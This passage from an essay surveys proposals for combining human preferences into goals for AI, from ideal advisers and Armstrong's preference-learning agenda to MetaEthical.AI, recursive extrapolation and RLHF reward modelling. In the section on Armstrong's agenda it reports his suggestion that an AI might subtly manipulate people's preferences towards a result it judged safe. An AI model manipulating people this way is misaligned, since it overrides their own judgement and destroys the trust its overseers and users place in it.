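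Two more objections concern experience. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Mara's adviser must compare life as a nun with life as a gambler. She could live the first, lose her memory of it, live the second, and then remember both. But remembering the convent as someone who has also been a gambler may be very different from living there, so she might still misjudge it. And if she had to recover memories of thousands of lives at once, she might go mad. One could require that the adviser stay sane, but perhaps nobody sufficiently like Mara would.

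Finally, an adviser used to a far better existence might decide that the real Mara would be better off dead. People imagining their own life after a severe brain injury may judge it the same way, because they compare it with the life they have now. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying complaint that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

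crazy88's post replies that a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, whereas an AI needs only a method that is accurate enough. It suggests a parliament of simulated Maras who start from different ages, develop along different paths, and then vote and trade with one another. Nobody in it has to live several lives or lose her memory. The post concedes that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that if most paths lead to madness, a randomly chosen parliament would be mostly mad. Detailed simulations might also be beings with moral claims of their own. The parliament does not clearly answer the worry that an adviser would prefer Mara dead.

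Yudkowsky responded that the adviser despises Mara's life because she measures it as a loss from her own position, and people typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Such judgements can produce circular preferences, so any method that ends with a consistent utility function has to remove them anyway. He also doubted that living a life makes someone the best judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he would not want that to count as a reason to give him any.

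The LessWrong essay *Against utilitarianism* points out that Sobel's demand for a judge who never errs would rule out every moral theory, because for any set of moral rules one can invent a case that depends on a question no computer could settle. A commenter on the essay quotes an objection by David Enoch that seems harder to answer. We have a reason to put good batteries in a watch because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the batteries would not matter. Likewise, if Mara's good is whatever her ideal adviser says, it is unclear why the adviser has to be well informed.

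### Building preferences from mental models

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong aims to construct a utility function from a person's current preferences, without using ideal advisers. He does not claim to discover a function that already existed. He starts from *partial preferences*, which are judgements within a person's own mental model that compare two situations along one dimension, such as "This is much worse if there are witnesses around." Because these judgements are in the mind and not in behaviour, the proof that behaviour cannot reveal preferences does not apply to them. Armstrong admits that counting them as the person's preferences is still a normative assumption.

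*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises the rest of the procedure. The AI sorts the partial preferences into levels, with meta-preferences above the preferences they concern, then combines them from the top level down, updating its method after each level. Along the way it removes the effects of false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect this to make them happy and respected, the AI records a preference for happiness and respect. If dating that person would bring neither, the AI steers them away from it. It would treat Otto's thirst the same way and give him the milk.

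Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the example of a robot with slightly inconsistent preferences that sorts red cubes ("rubes") and blue eggs ("bleggs") into bins.

| The robot's comparison | Strength for rubes | Strength for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |

Suppose a rube on the floor is worth 0, one in the right bin is worth *v* and one in the wrong bin is worth −*v*. The first comparison implies *v* is 10, and the second implies it is 12. Armstrong's method gives compromise values of 10.46 for rubes and 8.60 for bleggs.

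The robot also has meta-preferences. One is to treat rubes and bleggs alike. It has a strength of 1, so it moves every number one unit towards its counterpart, and the 20 and 17 become 19 and 18. A strength of 1.5 would have made them equal. Another is that only the bins should matter. Its strength of 2 is enough to delete two weak preferences about the conveyor belt.

A third meta-preference concerns the method. The robot's answers vary with the phrasing of the question, and it wants the AI to give less weight to preferences whose strength is uncertain. Doing so yields 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs. The final utility function is a weighted average of this result and the standard method's result. The first is weighted by the strength of the meta-preference, and the second by a default strength that the designers have to set. The designers therefore decide how easily a person can change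 the procedure.

Then purple cubes arrive. The robot could ignore them, count each as partly a rube, or put them in a bin between the other two. All three rules give the same results for everything the robot has seen before. People would face the same difficulty with digital minds, which resemble persons in some ways but not others.

A reader of the agenda raised a more serious case. He valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to extend this preference to every possible universe, since he could not tell which physical systems have such experiences. Armstrong agreed that machine learning cannot yet solve this problem. He assigned it to an earlier step, in which the AI works out what the concepts in a person's head refer to.

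The agenda corrects people's factual mistakes but not flaws in their character, so a bigoted or selfish person gets a bigoted or selfish utility function. People may also reject a result because a machine tells them it is what they really prefer. Armstrong suggested involving people in constructing it. He also thought that if the result seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate their preferences towards it. A reader replied that anyone who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more.

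### Idealised values written as code

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI relies more on idealisation. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) describes it as a program that takes a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain, and returns a goal for an AI. The program assumes unlimited computing power. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines its steps.

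The program first searches for the decision algorithm that each brain implements, described in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. To match the brain's workings, the description must lead to the same decision whether one lets the brain run for a moment and then translates its state into beliefs and preferences, or translates first and then runs the algorithm. Among the descriptions that pass this test, the program favours those that compress the brain's workings well, explain as much as possible, and represent the person as coherent and good at getting what they want.

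That last requirement is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said we need. It counts against the theory that Mara wants the opposite of everything she chooses, since she would then be terrible at getting what she wants. But it also favours the theory that she wants whatever she chooses, which would treat her mistakes as things she wants.

Ku's next step is meant to deal with this. A decision algorithm can include higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. The program simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines the continuations' values. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, if its decisions satisfy the person's own higher-order standards, and if nothing unrelated to those standards has distorted its values. Jeffrey's smoker, for example, would prefer to prefer abstaining. A future in which he thinks about his health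 and loses the taste for cigarettes would therefore get much more weight than one in which a blow to the head makes him indifferent to them. Finally, the program expresses each person's values in terms of facts about the world, so that it can compare and combine everyone's values.

A reader objected that one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards, so what counts as a distortion depends on those standards. Another reader pointed out that in the last step the program ranked outcomes but not lotteries, so it could not choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed to change this. The same reader noticed that the compromise between people depends on which outcomes count as the same, much as copies of a policy affect several of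 the normalisation rules.

In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku compared the program with a proposal by Christiano to simulate a whole person reflecting for a long time. The simulated person would keep their biases and might slowly go mad in such strange circumstances. Ku would extrapolate only the part of a person that reasons about what to value, but acknowledged the concern that the program may be brittle if its theory of what this part is turns out to be wrong.

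Writing the program exposed gaps in the philosophy that had gone unnoticed in prose, as Armstrong had hoped explicit models would. In 2019 about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. But nobody can run the whole program, so we cannot yet use it, as we can the three-step model, to work out where Mara and Joel should spend Saturday.

### Letting each version design the next

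The recursive proposal from the 2011 discussion would start with a rough CEV and let it write the rules for the next version. The commenter's questions for each version covered contradictory preferences, outcomes people could never have imagined, people who lack the expertise to foresee the results of what they want, and people who change their preferences to gain influence.

Whether this process ends depends on how the answers change from one version to the next. Suppose the only open question is how much weight to give an animal's preferences, where a person's have a weight of 1. The table shows the weights that follow from a starting weight of 1 or 0.

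| Each version's advice to the next | Starting from 1 | Starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move halfway to 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, … | 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, … | Settles at 0.2 |
| Use 1 minus the present weight | 0, 1, 0, … | 1, 0, 1, … | Cycles |
| Double the weight and add 1 | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 3, 7, … | Grows without limit |
| Round to 0 or 1 | 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 0, 0, … | Two stable ends |

The starting point affects the final outcome in every row except the first. The commenter thought that several stable outcomes would correspond to different cultures or interest groups, each pushing for the rules that benefit it most. In the last row, a group could win permanently by getting the initial weight above one half.

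The designers could run the process only once. crazy88's post cites Nick Tarleton's explanation that CEV should extrapolate our volition "once" and then act on it. Running it once always produces an answer, but even in the first row the answer would be 0.6 or 0.1 depending on where the designers began.

Another reader proposed an iterative process involving real people. The AI would offer a broad range of choices, let people pick a few, offer variations on those, and let them go back "a step or ten", as they do when buying a house. This would make the process less likely to drift from what people accept, though it works only for choices they can understand.

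### Preferences about other people's lives

Many people have preferences about how others live, and Armstrong's sum includes them. Suppose Vera belongs to a minority religion, and giving it up would lower her utility by 0.9 on the 0–1 scale. Each of her 100 neighbours slightly prefers that she convert, by 0.02. Their preferences add up to 2, which is more than 0.9, so the AI would arrange for Vera to convert.

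In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong worried that simple addition might give a majority too much power in such cases. One alternative is to ignore all preferences about other people. This would protect Vera but also discard a stranger's wish that she be free from oppression, along with most preferences about what kind of society to have.

A narrower alternative is to discard only anti-altruistic preferences, such as a wish that somebody suffer. People could still support punishment that deters crime or satisfies a victim, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice. Armstrong thought a majority might agree to this, since people often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. Discarding these preferences would also keep his fix for the whipping example from failing, since one person's wish to see Bob whipped could otherwise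 make whipping Pareto-optimal.

However, it might not help Vera, because her neighbours may sincerely believe they are saving her soul. The AI could dismiss their wish if the wish rests on a false belief, but then it needs a theory of informed preferences before it can add up anyone's preferences. Armstrong saw a similar difficulty with status, since wanting to rank higher than others is hard to distinguish from wanting them to rank lower.

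### Whether preferences are the right material

All these proposals begin with preferences, and most aim for a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that both choices are wrong. It claims that preferences omit much of what people mean by values such as kindness or dignity, and that assigning one number to each outcome hides the fact that some values have no common measure. It also denies that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and argues that even if they must, expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

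They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A good assistant might refuse to help Vera's neighbours, however strongly they felt.

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* responds to related critics, who reject preference-based accounts of what is good for people. It accepts that these theories face serious difficulties, but argues that the versions based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics claim and that economists may rely on them. For example, Otto's bleach is an objection to using his actual preferences, but not his informed ones. The paper defends a view of welfare and does not show that an AI should maximise welfare.

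Armstrong's case for utility functions is practical. He agrees that human preferences are nothing like utility functions, but he expects an AI that can modify itself to drift towards having one, and would rather choose an adequate one at the start. Utility functions are also easier to transfer to new situations. One reader of his agenda was still not convinced that they are the right kind of object, and accepted only that we need some formal way of combining preferences, which might produce a utility function.

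Negotiated standards seem well suited to the many limited AI systems in use today. They do not avoid the problem of aggregation, because the negotiators will disagree, and somebody has to decide who takes part and what happens if they fail to agree. Choosing a default point in bargaining theory raises the same questions.

### How AI training combines conflicting feedback

Developers already aggregate preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A lecture in the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* explains that developers rely on preferences where there is no right answer, such as which of two poems is better, and calls preferences an imperfect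 way to formulate the problem.

The reward model usually treats all the comparisons as if they came from one person who makes random errors. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, points out that people's choices may also depend on facts about them that are missing from the model's data. The model then averages over these hidden differences, and the average can be misleading.

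Suppose everyone values an extra unit of clarity at 1. Half of them value a joke at 5 and the other half at −3, so the average value of a joke is also 1. Under the standard formula for noisy choices, people pick the clearer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time. The people who like jokes pick the funnier answer 99% of the time and the others pick it 5% of the time, which averages 52%. A single noisy person who picked the funnier answer 52% of the time would value a joke at only 0.08. A reward model fitted to such comparisons would therefore give clarity about twelve times as much weight as jokes, although a sum of utilities gives them equal weight.

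*The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a small change to the fitting step, so that the reward model learns only which answer most people choose, not how large the majority is. In the example, people would choose between an extra joke and *k* extra units of clarity. The joke is better by 5 − *k* for one half and worse by 3 + *k* for the other. The vote ties when these are equal, at *k* = 1, which is the correct exchange rate. The method finds this rate because the two groups lie equally far on either side of the average. If nine people slightly wanted jokes and a tenth person hated them, the majority could choose jokes even though they lowered total utility.

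The paper proves that, under assumptions it describes as mild, its method converges to the population's ranking given enough data. It also gives the first polynomial bounds on the error from a limited sample in this setting. In simulations, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% under standard RLHF to 8% under the paper's method. However, the simulated population consisted of digital twins. Earlier tests found that such twins often miss what distinguishes one person from another, so real people may disagree in ways the simulation does not capture.

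Like Armstrong's sum, an average of utilities needs a common scale, but the standard formula measures each person's utilities in units of the noise in their own choices. Someone who picks the clearer answer 95% of the time appears to value clarity at 2.9, and someone who picks it 73% of the time appears to value it at 1. The first person may care more, or may have read the answers more carefully.
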